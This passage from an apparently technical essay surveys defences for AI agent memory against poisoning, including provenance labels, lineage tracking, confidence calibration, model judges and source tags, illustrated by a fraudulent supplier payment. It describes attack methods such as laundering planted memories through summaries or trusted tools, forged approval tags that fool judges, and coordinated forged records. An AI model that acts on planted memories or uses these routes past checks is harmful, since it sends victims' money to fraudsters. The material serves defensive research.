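In PPMF, a tool's output inherits the lowest trust of its inputs. Louck applies a similar rule at the moment of the call, because software often can't inspect what happens inside a tool. Louck treats the output as trusted only if all the inputs are trusted and the tool is on a list of authoritative sources. The list is needed because a tool with trusted inputs can still return untrusted content. For example, an employee's email search can return messages from strangers, so email search shouldn't be on the list.

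The third rule is that a merged record should keep all the sources of the records it combines. The *Memory provenance plan* (2026) for the open-source agent OpenClaw uses ordinary code to do this, and specifies that "the model never carries provenance." The model proposes adding a memory, merging it with earlier entries or replacing one, and names the earlier entries involved. For a merge, the code copies all the origins of the earlier entries to the new one.

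But the code still relies on the model to name the entries it merged. If the model left out the web page's entry, the code would not copy that entry's origin. A more cautious version could copy the origins of every entry the model was shown, though this would attach some origins that had no influence. OpenClaw designed the list mainly to let operators find and delete memories derived from a given session. It classifies origins as owner, agent, untrusted or system, but the plan does not use these classes to approve payments.

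Keeping the full list is better than storing only the minimum, because software can always calculate the minimum from the list but not the reverse. An employee who sees a record marked EXTERNAL knows that something in it is weak, and can use the list to find which source to check.

Other designs apply the same principle. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a paper on privacy, a summary of several records inherits the access restrictions of all of them. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that keeps information between requests. Its rule covers the conditions under which a step runs as well as the data in the step. For example, if a web page determined which supplier to pay, the payment would have the page's low trust level even if the account number came from the accounting system.

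These ideas go back to an integrity model that Kenneth Biba published at the MITRE Corporation in 1977. Biba gave programs and data integrity levels so that less reliable information could not corrupt more reliable information. According to a summary on the website Softpanorama, contact with low-level information can lower an object's level. Under one of Biba's policies, the low-water mark, a program drops to the level of the least reliable data it has read and can no longer change anything above that level. Similarly, once a model that consolidates memories has read a web page, its output should rank no higher than the page. In agent memory, the label also has to survive until someone uses the memory weeks or months later.

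### MemLineage

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) combines digital signatures with a record of which memories influenced which. The system signs each memory and adds it to a log that exposes later tampering. A signature can't show that a summary came from an untrusted source, because the agent did write and sign the summary. To detect this, the system relies on links from each memory to the memories it was derived from.

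Every link has a weight between 0 and 1. The simple version gives a weight of 1 to every entry that was in the model's context when it wrote the new memory. In another version, a second language model estimates how much each entry influenced the new memory. Ouyang and Hou also describe a method based on the model's internal attention values, but they report no results for it.

A new memory inherits the worst label among the parents whose links exceed a threshold *τ*:

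trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }.

Here *c* is the new memory, *p* a parent and *w* the weight of the link. The labels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside content, so taking the maximum has the same effect as the minimum rule. The researchers prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites as long as every link in the chain exceeds the threshold.

That condition can easily fail when a model judges the links. In one of the researchers' examples, the judge gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the weight before it. The fifth link has a weight of about 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3, the web page's label disappears at the fifth rewriting. A threshold that seems safe after one summary can therefore be much too high for an agent that summarizes its summaries.

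Ouyang and Hou first tested MemLineage with scripted attacks, using the simple version of the links. One attack inserted entries without a valid signature, another got poisoned entries stored under the agent's own signature, and a third passed outside content through a summary. All three succeeded when no defence was in place. Signatures alone stopped only the first, while MemLineage stopped all three. These tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would work in practice, because the script fixed both the attacks and the agent's behaviour.

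The tests with real models were small. In a two-session task without a defence, an agent using gpt-5.3-codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials, and one using gpt-5.4-mini did so in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither agent took it. The reported 95% interval for zero successes in 20 trials still allows a true rate of up to 16%. In six AgentDojo banking cases, one attack succeeded without a defence. When the researchers deliberately made the agent gullible, all six attacks succeeded without a defence and none did with MemLineage.

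MemLineage labels a new memory as trusted when no link exceeds the threshold, so an attacker who can weaken or remove the links can make outside content look safe. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, one attack succeeded when the agent saved a summary without recording its parent, and another succeeded when the link to the outside source had a weight of 0.2 and the threshold was 0.3. A stricter setting that blocked sensitive actions based on memories without parents stopped the missing-parent attack. It also blocked one of four harmless test workflows, the one in which the user had directly stored an instruction to send an email.

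### Louck's test of lineage

Louck's larger comparison, MEM-INV-Bench, focuses on this weakness. It tested eight models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in scenarios where a recalled memory could lead to a payment, a changed setting or a data disclosure. The figures below are attack success rates across all eight models, and the laundering column averages the three methods of hiding a source.

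| Check | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the memory's content | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% |
| Louck's origin labels | 0% | 0% |

Every check allowed all the legitimate actions that independent trusted sources supported. Louck's system required the user to confirm legitimate actions that were based on outside content and lacked this support.

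The zero in the last row and the failures above it are weaker evidence than they look. Louck built all the competing checks himself as simplified versions of published methods, each with a fixed rule. The information-flow check, modelled on the systems CaMeL and Fides, treats everything in memory as clean because those systems protect a single session. It therefore allows everything an undefended agent would do, and its results are the same. The benchmark usefully shows how often current models try to act on planted memories, but whether a check stops them depends mostly on the rule Louck wrote for it.

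The 47% for lineage follows in the same way. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 74% of the time through the agent's summary, 68% through a trusted tool and 61% through false agreement. If lineage stops none of the attacks through the summary or the tool and all of those through false agreement, the average success rate is 47%.

Louck's lineage check also differs somewhat from MemLineage. In the benchmark, summarizing a memory removes its link to the outside source, and the check then treats the memory as trusted. The same can happen in MemLineage if its judge gives the link too low a weight or if the agent fails to record a parent. But the simple version that Ouyang and Hou used for their main results links a summary to everything the agent had just retrieved, and it stopped a laundered summary in their test. In a second study by Louck, the lineage check allowed 24.4% of undisguised attacks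 because it let correctly labelled outside memories drive actions. MemLineage's gate is designed to refuse such actions.

The comparison does establish that a lineage system is unsafe if it can lose a link and then assume that the memory is trustworthy. Refusing whenever the links are unclear would fix this for summaries, though Louck found that attacks using trusted tools still got through. MemLineage had already reported the missing-link problem, so two groups agree on it. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the comparison yet, although Louck has published the necessary code and data.

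Louck ran a more practical test with Mem0, the memory product that rewrites and merges its entries, and kept the origin labels in a separate record that Mem0 could not alter. Across six models, attacks succeeded in half of 96 trials without the labels and in none of 96 with them. The test covered only two attack scenarios, but it suggests that a company can protect source information without replacing its memory software.

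### The cost of the minimum rule

Under the minimum rule, rewriting can lower a memory's authority but never raise it. As an agent keeps merging its memories, more of them become untrusted, an effect researchers call label creep.

Repeated merging can quickly mix outside content into most of an agent's records. Suppose one record in ten comes from outside content, and each consolidation merges five records chosen at random. After one round, 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the merged records have at least one outside source. After a second round, the share rises to 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. Real agents merge records by subject, so the outside-source labels would spread less evenly, starting with the subjects that an agent researches most on the web.

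Labelling whole sessions makes the problem worse. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, calls this approach sound but unusable, because one excerpt from a web page makes everything from the session untrusted. AgentKernel labels individual memories instead, so it has to work out which parts of the source text support each one. An attacker can write text that makes this hard, and a memory may then be labelled as more trustworthy than it should be. AgentKernel accepts that risk and relies on separate restrictions on what the agent's tools can do.

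More precise tracking can remove some of the unnecessary labels. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs contributed to a model's output and keeps only their labels. With an agent built on Qwen3-8B, this removed 50.0% of the label creep, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. Almost all the links from attacks kept their labels, and no attack got through the integrity check. But like MemLineage's judged version, it only estimates influence, and a missed link could restore the authority of a fraudster's account number. That risk may be acceptable when the assistant drafts a letter to Harlow, but for a $40,000 transfer the company would do better to keep the extra labels and ask someone to check the number.

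Better design can't solve the problem completely. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated systems of different sizes and structures. It found that the number of components and the way tools were distributed among agents strongly affected how far labels spread, but that no arrangement could prevent all loss of usefulness. An agent that follows the minimum rule for long enough therefore also needs a safe way to raise a label again. In PPMF, this is a recorded confirmation from the user.

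## Why low-confidence memories should not drive irreversible actions

An assistant could save people time by storing a confidence number with each remembered fact and paying without asking for confirmation when the number is high enough. The required number depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort a check would take. For a $40,000 transfer, the required number is higher than any a language model can justify.

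### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the assistant is about to pay Harlow's invoice using the account number in its memory. Let *p* be the probability that the number is right, *G* the gain if it is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of a check that would establish which, such as phoning someone at Harlow whom the company already knows.

If the assistant pays at once, the payment is worth on average

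*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

If an employee checks first, the company spends *c* whatever the result. It still gains *G* when the number is right, and it keeps its money when the number is wrong. Checking first is therefore worth

*pG* − *c*.

The term *pG* appears in both expressions and cancels, so paying at once is better only when (1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, which means

*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

If a mistaken transfer would lose $40,000 and a phone call costs $5, *p* must exceed 0.999875. If the company could recall the transfer and the error cost only $20 in fees and staff time, *p* would only have to exceed 0.75.

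| Cost of an error | Confidence needed to skip a $5 check | Tolerable errors |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.75 | 1 in 4 |
| $100 | 0.95 | 1 in 20 |
| $1,000 | 0.995 | 1 in 200 |
| $40,000 | 0.999875 | 1 in 8,000 |

The $20 figure requires a recall that almost never fails, so a transfer that the company can only sometimes recall counts as irreversible for this purpose. If the bank recovered the money half the time, the average loss would still be $20,000 and the threshold 0.99975. For the average loss to fall to $20, the bank would have to recover the money in 1,999 cases out of 2,000, even if requesting a recall cost nothing.

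The gain *G* affects whether a memory is worth checking at all, but not whether to check it before acting. A check beats doing nothing when *pG* > *c*, so even a doubtful memory can be worth checking. If prompt payment earns a $400 discount, a $5 call pays for itself as long as the number has more than a 1.25% chance of being right.

The rule assumes that the company cares only about average results. A small firm that could not survive a $40,000 loss should require a higher *p*. The rule also assumes that the check is instant and never wrong.

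Suppose instead that the check catches a wrong number with probability *d* and never rejects a right one. The threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*dL*), which is 0.999861 for *d* = 0.9 and so hardly changes. The company's confidence after a check changes more. If *p* was 0.99 before the call and the call turns up no problem, *p* rises only to about 0.9990. This is still below the threshold, so a second $5 check is worthwhile. After two passed checks, *p* is about 0.9999, and the assistant can pay.

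This calculation works only if the two checks fail independently. If the employee phones the number printed on a fraudster's web page, the fraudster will answer and confirm the account. *d* is close to zero for that kind of error, and a second call to the same number is no more likely to catch it.

A slow check has a higher *c*. If a three-day check makes the company lose its $400 discount, the threshold falls to about 0.99. Meeting that threshold still takes far better evidence than one web page, so the assistant has reason to find a faster check.

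Economists have a more general version of this argument. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody could later restore it and people would learn more about its value over time. They showed that even a decision-maker who cares only about average returns should set a higher bar for development than a simple comparison of expected benefits and costs, because developing now gives up the chance to act on what people learn later. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value.

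For Harlow's invoice, the corresponding value is (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*, the expected saving from checking first instead of paying at once. At *p* = 0.99 it is $395. In Arrow and Fisher's setting, information arrives over time, but here the company has to seek it out. Holding the payment for a week makes it no safer unless someone phones Harlow. Waiting can also do lasting harm, for instance if Harlow stops deliveries over the unpaid bill, and the company must include that harm in *c*.

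### What a confidence number measures

The rule needs the probability that this account is the right one for this payment today. A stored confidence number often measures something else.

A confidence score might be the chance that the model copied the digits correctly, or an estimate of how often the source is right. A model can copy a fraudster's page perfectly, so a record can have a 0.99 chance of being copied correctly and almost no chance of being true. Combining several high probabilities also gives a lower one. If the
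 copy has a 0.99 chance of being right, the source 0.95, and Harlow has a 0.98 chance of having kept the same bank, the chance that the account number is right is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.92. The $40,000 transfer would need a check even if all three estimates were perfect.

Zhu and Wu's Agent Zero Memory attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to every answer and lets the answer cite only stored items that the model opened. This protects well against invented memories but not against stored pages with false information, because the model can open such a page, cite it correctly and be confident that it contains the answer. Agent Zero Memory's scores of 95.60% and 93.60% on two benchmarks of long conversations likewise measure how well it recalls what people said, not whether those statements were true.

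A memory can also mislead when everything behind it is true. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) had six language models form memories from pairs of histories that differed in one respect. Some changes put false information into the history or memory. Others left each experience genuine but changed its supporting context, which experiences the agent kept, or the order in which it consolidated them. They counted only questions that the agent handled as intended both without memory and with the unaltered memory. All five kinds of change could induce the wrong behavior, though the effect of order depended on how the system updated its memory.

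At Harlow, three correct deposits for export orders could lead the model to conclude that all payments go to the account ending 4417. Each of the three records deserves high confidence, so averaging their confidence levels would hide the false generalization.

### How well stated confidence matches results

A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Developers often get a confidence number by asking the model for one, since many commercial models don't expose their internal probabilities.

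In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence in their preferred answers averaged 88%, but 79% of those answers were right. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest part of a test about life expectancy, their confidence was 34.2% when the true chance of being right was 9.6%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the other models.

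A newer test shows more variation between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and graded them by the Brier score, the average of (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)², where *pᵢ* is the stated probability and *yᵢ* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among the newest.

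The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a score of 0.103 doesn't measure calibration alone. The test still shows that a company can't assume a recent model's confidence numbers are usable.

Small models seem especially poor at stating how likely they are to be right, and developers may choose them for memory writing because they are cheap. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Several of the memory-writing models that Xu and colleagues tested were this size.

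Even the best of these results fall far short of what the transfer requires. ffrench-Constant's team asked for a number from 0 to 100. In whole percentages, 99 is too low for a $40,000 payment, and the only higher answer is 100, which means certainty. A finer scale wouldn't help much, because someone would have to verify that its scores were accurate. To show with 95% confidence that a model errs less than once in 8,000 cases, a tester would need about 24,000 consecutive cases without a mistake.

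A company can use its past results to correct some overconfidence. If account numbers marked 90% are right 79% of the time, software can treat 90% as 79%. This is sensible for routine decisions with thresholds around 75%, where a few hundred past cases give a useful estimate. However, the correction depends on future errors resembling past ones, and a fraudster has a strong incentive to cause errors that differ from them.

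### When an attacker chooses the errors

Calibration describes a whole group of facts. Suppose the company's memory contains 10,000 account numbers, each with a confidence of 0.9999, and one is wrong. The confidence is perfectly calibrated and high enough for the rule. A fraudster then plants ten false numbers that look like the others and receive the same confidence. Now 11 of the 10,010 numbers are wrong, so the average confidence is too high by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Few calibration tests would detect this, but the error rate is about eleven times higher and no longer meets the standard for a $40,000 transfer.

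The fraudster also chooses which suppliers to impersonate, and he picks those with large bills, whereas an honest typing error is about as likely to affect a $50 bill as a large one. Ten successful transfers of $40,000 each would cost the company $400,000. For every payment he targets, the account number is wrong, however high its recorded confidence.

An attacker who can run the same model or a similar one can keep rewording a false record until it scores well on the company's test, whereas an honest error doesn't change in response to the test.

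Most calibration studies do not use questions chosen to mislead the model. In one of the six sets in the study by Michael and colleagues, however, models saw ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false, and stated how likely each was to be correct. They tended to be overconfident. This set is closer to the memory problem because a model grading a memory also judges a plausible statement that somebody else supplied.

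### Low confidence and unknown source

A low confidence number should mean that somebody has assessed a fact and found it doubtful. If the source is unknown, there may be no basis for an assessment, and storing 0.5 would wrongly suggest that one was made. When an error would cost less than $10 and a check costs $5, the rule's threshold is below 0.5, so software would act on this arbitrary number without checking the fact.

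The Admiralty system for grading intelligence reports, which grew out of British naval intelligence and which NATO still uses in a similar form, grades a report's source and content separately. The letters A to E run from a reliable source to an unreliable one, and F means that nobody can judge the source's reliability. The numbers 1 to 5 run from information that other sources confirm to information that is improbable, and 6 means that nobody can judge its truth. F and 6 therefore mark a lack of knowledge rather than the worst grade. A source graded F may have no record at all, while an unreliable source has a bad one.

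The company could grade its evidence about Harlow like this.

| Evidence | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the accounting system that Harlow has confirmed by phone | B | 1 |
| Email from Harlow's known account manager, giving an account in another firm's name | B | 4 |
| Page by an unknown author, with the same number as the confirmed entry | F | 1 |
| Page by an unknown author, with nothing to compare it to | F | 6 |

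With a single score, B4 and F1 could easily get the same middling value, even though they call for different responses. For B4, an employee should phone the account manager, because someone may have taken over the manager's email account. For F1, the assistant can ignore the page and rely on the confirmed entry. For F6, someone first has to find out who wrote the page, or get the number elsewhere.

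The grades are words, not probabilities, so software can't insert them into the rule. PPMF labels missing information UNKNOWN and ranks it below outside content. This is safe for payments, though the ranking doesn't show whether the company knows that a source is poor or knows nothing about it. When the threshold is 0.999875, the software should hold the payment in both cases, because neither gives the company grounds for such a high *p*.

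### Scoring a memory by its content

Some developers propose estimating how dangerous a memory is instead of how likely it is to be true. Faizan's Forcepoint article *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a "memory risk engine" that scores each memory before the agent stores it. Phrases such as "remember this" or "from now on" add 30 points, and so does a contact the organization has never dealt with. A conflict with an existing memory adds 40, and any change to a sensitive subject such as banking details adds 20. The score also depends on the source's reputation. The engine can reject or quarantine a high-scoring memory, or ask the user to confirm it.

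The rules are fast, an employee can see why a memory scored badly, and most of the rules work even on old records that don't list a source. The conflict rule would catch a common fraud, the false notice that a supplier has changed banks. A genuine notice from Harlow would get the same 60 points, 40 for the conflict and 20 for the subject, but it is reasonable to hold both for an employee to check.

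The engine is weaker when no earlier number exists. If a web page gives the first account number the company has stored for Harlow, in ordinary wording, only the 20 points for banking details are fixed. Faizan's sample code, which he describes as a proof of concept and not production software, has the same weakness. It adds 25 points for each of four kinds of wording and 25 if the user hasn't confirmed the memory, and the agent refuses to use a memory that scores 50 or more. The sentence "Harlow Components takes payment to the account ending 4417" passes because it gets only the 25 points for missing confirmation. "Harlow is an approved vendor" gets 50 for the words "approved" and "vendor" and fails, even if the user has confirmed it.

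*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a planted memory often looks harmless by itself and does damage only in combination with a particular request. It cites a benchmark in which advanced model-based detectors missed 66% of poisoned memories. A-MemGuard therefore compares memories with each other. For each request, the agent retrieves several related memories and reasons from each one separately. Software discards any memory whose reasoning differs too much from the rest, and saves the bad reasoning as a "lesson" for the agent to consult before later actions.

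In tests on a health-record agent, A-MemGuard reduced attack success at the retrieval stage from 100% to about 2% or less. Attack success over the whole task fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the retrieval method. For the kind of attack that Dong and colleagues developed, the success rate on general questions fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with a Llama model. On ordinary tasks, A-MemGuard was more accurate than the competing defences, though one health-record agent's accuracy dropped from 83.0% to 71.3%.

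These are substantial improvements, but they depend on Wei and colleagues' assumption that most memories are genuine. The method worked better with more memories to compare, and the attack's success rate over the whole task fell from 42% to 4% when the agent retrieved eight memories instead of two. By contrast, Sunil and colleagues found that in an agent without this defence, retrieving ten records instead of three restored much of the attack's effectiveness. Extra records help when the genuine ones outnumber the planted ones and software uses the majority to remove the rest.

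A new supplier may have only one record, so there is no majority to check it against. An attacker can also create a majority. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, defeated A-MemGuard by planting forged records that supported one another. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, argue that such coordinated attacks are easier to see in the records' metadata than in their wording, which is another reason to store metadata.

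### Louck's test of a model judge

Louck tested whether content-scoring systems only need a better threshold. He had a language model score each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, then varied the score at which software blocked the action. The test used three models, 81 attacks in which one of his methods had laundered the planted memory, and 27 legitimate actions.

| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed, out of 27 | Laundered attacks that succeeded, out of 81 |
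|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 20 | 23 | 15 |
| 50 | 24 | 18 |
| 75 | All | 21 |
| 100 | All | 45 |

The only threshold that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action. A threshold of 5 let three attacks through and blocked two thirds of legitimate actions. Louck's origin labels again stopped every attack without blocking legitimate actions.

Moving the judge's threshold from 100 to 75 cut successful attacks by more than half without blocking any legitimate work, but this is too little protection for a large payment. At a threshold of 75, about 26% of attacks succeed, so each attempt against a $40,000 invoice costs the company about $10,400 on average. Under the decision rule, ignoring honest errors, the company could rely on the judge and skip a $5 phone call only if fewer than about one payment in 2,000 was the target of such an attack, which it has no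 reliable way of knowing.

With only 27 legitimate cases, each is almost 4% of the total, and a better prompt or a stronger model might well improve the results. Louck's explanation for the failure is more convincing than the figures. After laundering, malicious and legitimate memories both read as harmless, so no threshold can separate them. Ouyang and Hou give the same reason for doubting filters that inspect memories at retrieval.

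Results also depended heavily on the judge's model. In a separate comparison across eight models, Louck found that the judge using gpt-5-chat flagged nothing, so attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge stopped every attack, but the agent's task completion rate fell from 96% to 81%. Across all eight models, with the judge in place, 6.5% of blatant attacks succeeded, compared with 12.9% of attacks whose planted text included forged approvals such as "[Finance-verified]". Against undefended agents, the attacks with forged approvals had succeeded less often than the blatant ones (22.2% compared with 43.8%), so the forgeries seem to have worked mainly on the judge.

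### Where scores are useful

Confidence scores can still be useful, because ranking facts is easier than assigning them exact probabilities, and models can often rank them reasonably well. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and give its estimate for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. When a problem it settled was compared with one it didn't, the settled problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time (a ranking score of 0.714), compared with 50% by chance. A company could use a ranking of that quality to decide which memories an employee should review first, but not to approve a payment.

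Scores can also help an agent choose among its memories. *MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, keeps a confidence value and a verifier's verdict with each memory of a past task. It uses them to rank memories, give risky ones less weight and retire outdated ones. It outperformed ReasoningBank, the strongest earlier memory method in the comparison, in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains were 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on WebArena, a test of web tasks, and 2.4 to 3.5 points on terminal and programming tasks. Filtering memories once, when the agent stored them, accounted for only part of the improvement.

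Those benchmarks measure ordinary work, where a verifier can usually tell whether the agent succeeded. A fraudulent payment could pass verification, because the bank would accept the transfer and the invoice would appear settled. The agent might then store the fraudster's account number as one that worked for a payment, with higher confidence than before.

It is safest to let a low score add checks but never let a high score remove them. If Harlow's record has a low score, software can hold a payment it would otherwise allow, or move the record to the top of an employee's review list. A high score shouldn't release a $40,000 transfer that still lacks an approval. An attacker could still exploit this rule by planting contradictions that lower the scores of accurate records and needlessly delay payments. If that happens often, employees may start approving held payments without checking them.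 Even so, a late payment is much easier to correct than a transfer to a fraudster.

For actions the company can reverse cheaply, such as preparing a draft payment, the assistant may need only a score, because a $5 verification would cost more than the error.

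## Whether a model heeds source labels

The simplest way to use a memory's source is to show it to the model. Software could write "source: outside web page" beside Harlow's account number in the prompt and add a standing instruction not to act on outside sources. This requires no gate, but whether it protects a $40,000 transfer depends on how consistently the label changes what the model does.

### Changing only the source

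Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested this on 450 tasks in which an agent must choose its next tool call. They wrote 250 of the tasks and adapted the rest from two public benchmarks, one about retail and airline service, the other about calling software functions. Each task has one right answer and eight pieces of context, such as the user's request, a trusted lookup, an old memory or a note from outside.

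They graded the choice of tool and two of its arguments separately, for a total of 1,350 decisions. A source can matter for one part of an action and not for another. An old note with a different account number for Harlow is irrelevant to whether to call the payment tool, but the model has to choose between that number and the right one.

For each decision, the researchers took a prompt that contained the right evidence and added one statement, which either supported the right answer or suggested a different one. The prompt also contained a rule that the user's current request, trusted current records and explicit policies may determine the action, while outside notes and stale records may not. They ran the prompt twice and changed only the statement's label, which was TRUSTED_CURRENT in one run and UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL in the other, so any difference between the runs comes from the label.

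They first measured how strongly each model favoured the right answer. If the answer consists of *m* tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time), and *qₜ* is the probability the model gives to token *t* after the prompt *P* and the earlier tokens, the score is

*v*(*P*) = Σₜ [log *qₜ* − log(1 − *qₜ*)].

Across four models, a rival statement lowered this score by an average of 2.079 when marked as trusted and 1.098 when marked as untrusted. The untrusted label removed a little under half of the statement's effect, although under the prompt's rule, it should have removed all of it. Supporting statements raised the score by 0.448 when marked as trusted and lowered it by 0.052 when marked as untrusted.

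The researchers then had five models produce complete actions. Switching the label changed the action in 5.4% of pairs with a rival statement and 1.7% of pairs with a supporting one. Most of the changes with a rival statement were improvements, so the 5.4% isn't an error rate. In these pairs, the untrusted label turned a wrong answer into a right one 4.0% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 1.2% of the time.

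Labels therefore help on balance, but a statement marked as untrusted can still mislead a model. The models chose wrongly in 6.7% of decisions with no added statement, and in 9.5% when the researchers added a competing statement marked as untrusted.

### What an explicit rule changed

The researchers repeated the test without the rule about permitted sources but kept the labels. The table shows how often each model chose wrongly.

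| Model | Nothing added, with rule | Untrusted rival, with rule | Untrusted rival, without rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 1.0% | 2.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 7.4% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 28.1% | 27.2% |
| All five | 6.7% | 9.5% | 14.9% |

The rule is worth including, since it cut errors by about a third overall and by far more with Mistral. But it made almost no difference with DeepSeek, and a model's size didn't predict the benefit. A company would have to test the rule on the model it uses, and again after changing models.

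The rule also reduced errors when the rival statement was marked as trusted, from 15.9% to 12.2%. These figures count any departure from the original answer as an error, although a trusted current record could justify one. The label changed the action about as often with the rule (5.4% of pairs) as without it (5.1%). Part of the benefit seems to be that the models became warier of rival claims, whatever their source.

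Even Mistral's 2.7% error rate is more than 200 times the rate that would justify skipping a $5 check on a $40,000 transfer. This comparison is rough because Liao and colleagues put a rival claim into each of these prompts. Ordinary work would contain fewer, though a fraudster would add one deliberately.

The choice of models is a more serious limitation. All five are open models from 2024 and 2025, well behind the best systems of October 2026, and newer models may follow such labels more closely. The scoring method needs token probabilities that commercial services rarely provide. Liao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini only with a weaker method, which measured how much the models' yes-or-no judgments shifted when the unauthorized context was removed.

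### When the weak source is the only one

In the tests above, the prompt always contained the right evidence. Harlow's case is harder if Harlow is a new supplier and the only account number in memory came from a web page.

Another experiment by Liao and colleagues comes close to this. They removed one piece of valid evidence from each prompt, then put the same statement back either as trusted evidence or as an outside note. Qwen3-4B and Mistral chose wrongly in 58.7% of decisions without the statement, 6.1% when it was trusted evidence, and 7.7% when it was an outside note. The two versions led to the same answer 96.9% of the time.

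The missing statement was true, so the benchmark counted its use as a success. If the statement had given a fraudster's account number, a model that used it the same way would have sent the fraudster the money.

This experiment had no explicit rule about sources, so the researchers added one that forbade using outside content as evidence, even when it supported a plausible value. With the rule, the outside note still raised the answer's score by 94.5% as much as the trusted version did, down from 97.3% without it. The researchers report only scores for this variant, so the rule's effect on actions could be larger. Still, the rule seems to have little effect when the model has no other source for the answer.

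A model can also follow an old memory when better evidence is missing. In one task, the current user authorized two bags on a flight and a stale preference said four. Qwen3-4B chose two. It chose four when the current authorization was removed, and went back to two when the stale preference was removed as well. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, ranging from 0.5% to 4.1% depending on the model. Most of Qwen3-4B's errors after such a removal came from the missing evidence rather than the unauthorized material, since it was wrong about 27% of the time whether or not that material stayed in the prompt.

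Liao and colleagues also scored all 256 subsets of the eight pieces of context in each task to see which combinations mattered. When some evidence was missing, unauthorized rival statements accounted for about 2.7 percentage points more of the combined influence than they would if labels were assigned at random. This excess disappeared with the full prompt. Unauthorized rivals also had no more influence than other competing statements in the same role. A statement may therefore influence the model mainly because it offers a different answer, and only slightly because of its source.

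### Source cues without a gate

Liao and colleagues used mostly plain claims as rival statements. Xu and colleagues tested planted instructions that had passed through a memory. In one variant, they left out PPMF's gate and asked the model that wrote the memories to include readable notes about where the content came from.

| Attacks and memory writer | Attack success without source notes | Attack success with source notes |
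|---|---|---|
| Invented, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.867 | 0.967 |
| Invented, Llama3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.083 | 0.219 |

The notes did not reduce attack success in any of the three cases, and in two of them more attacks succeeded. This is probably because a model that records a source carefully also keeps more of the source's content, including the planted instruction. In a fourth setting, built from recorded agent runs, attack success fell from 1.000 to zero, but Xu and colleagues attribute this to how they converted the recordings.

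The source notes contained enough information to stop the attacks. When ordinary software used the notes to filter the same memories before the agent acted, no attack succeeded in any of these settings and the filter blocked no legitimate actions. An attacker who could imitate the notes might still get past the filter. Xu and colleagues don't mention any instruction telling the agent how to treat the notes, so the experiment shows only that notes without a rule are inadequate.

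Their other text-based method, Self-Ask, infers a memory's source from its wording. The strict version accepts only memories that look as if the user confirmed them, and it blocked every legitimate action in recorded agent runs. The permissive version also accepts memories that look like the user's history, which is the kind of text laundering produces, and it let through 98.4% of attacks.

Xu and colleagues found a similar split with 3,680 web pages from BrowseSafe-Bench, a public test of hidden instructions. The strict version again refused everything, while the permissive one allowed 98.5% of legitimate actions and 60.9% of attacks. The strict version did succeed in a small test with 11 attacks and 5 legitimate actions, in which the legitimate memories contained a visible confirmation phrase. But an attacker can write the same phrase on a web page, so this result offers little reassurance.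 Xu and colleagues don't make clear whether a language model or fixed rules judged the wording, so a capable model might do better.

### Better labels, better answers

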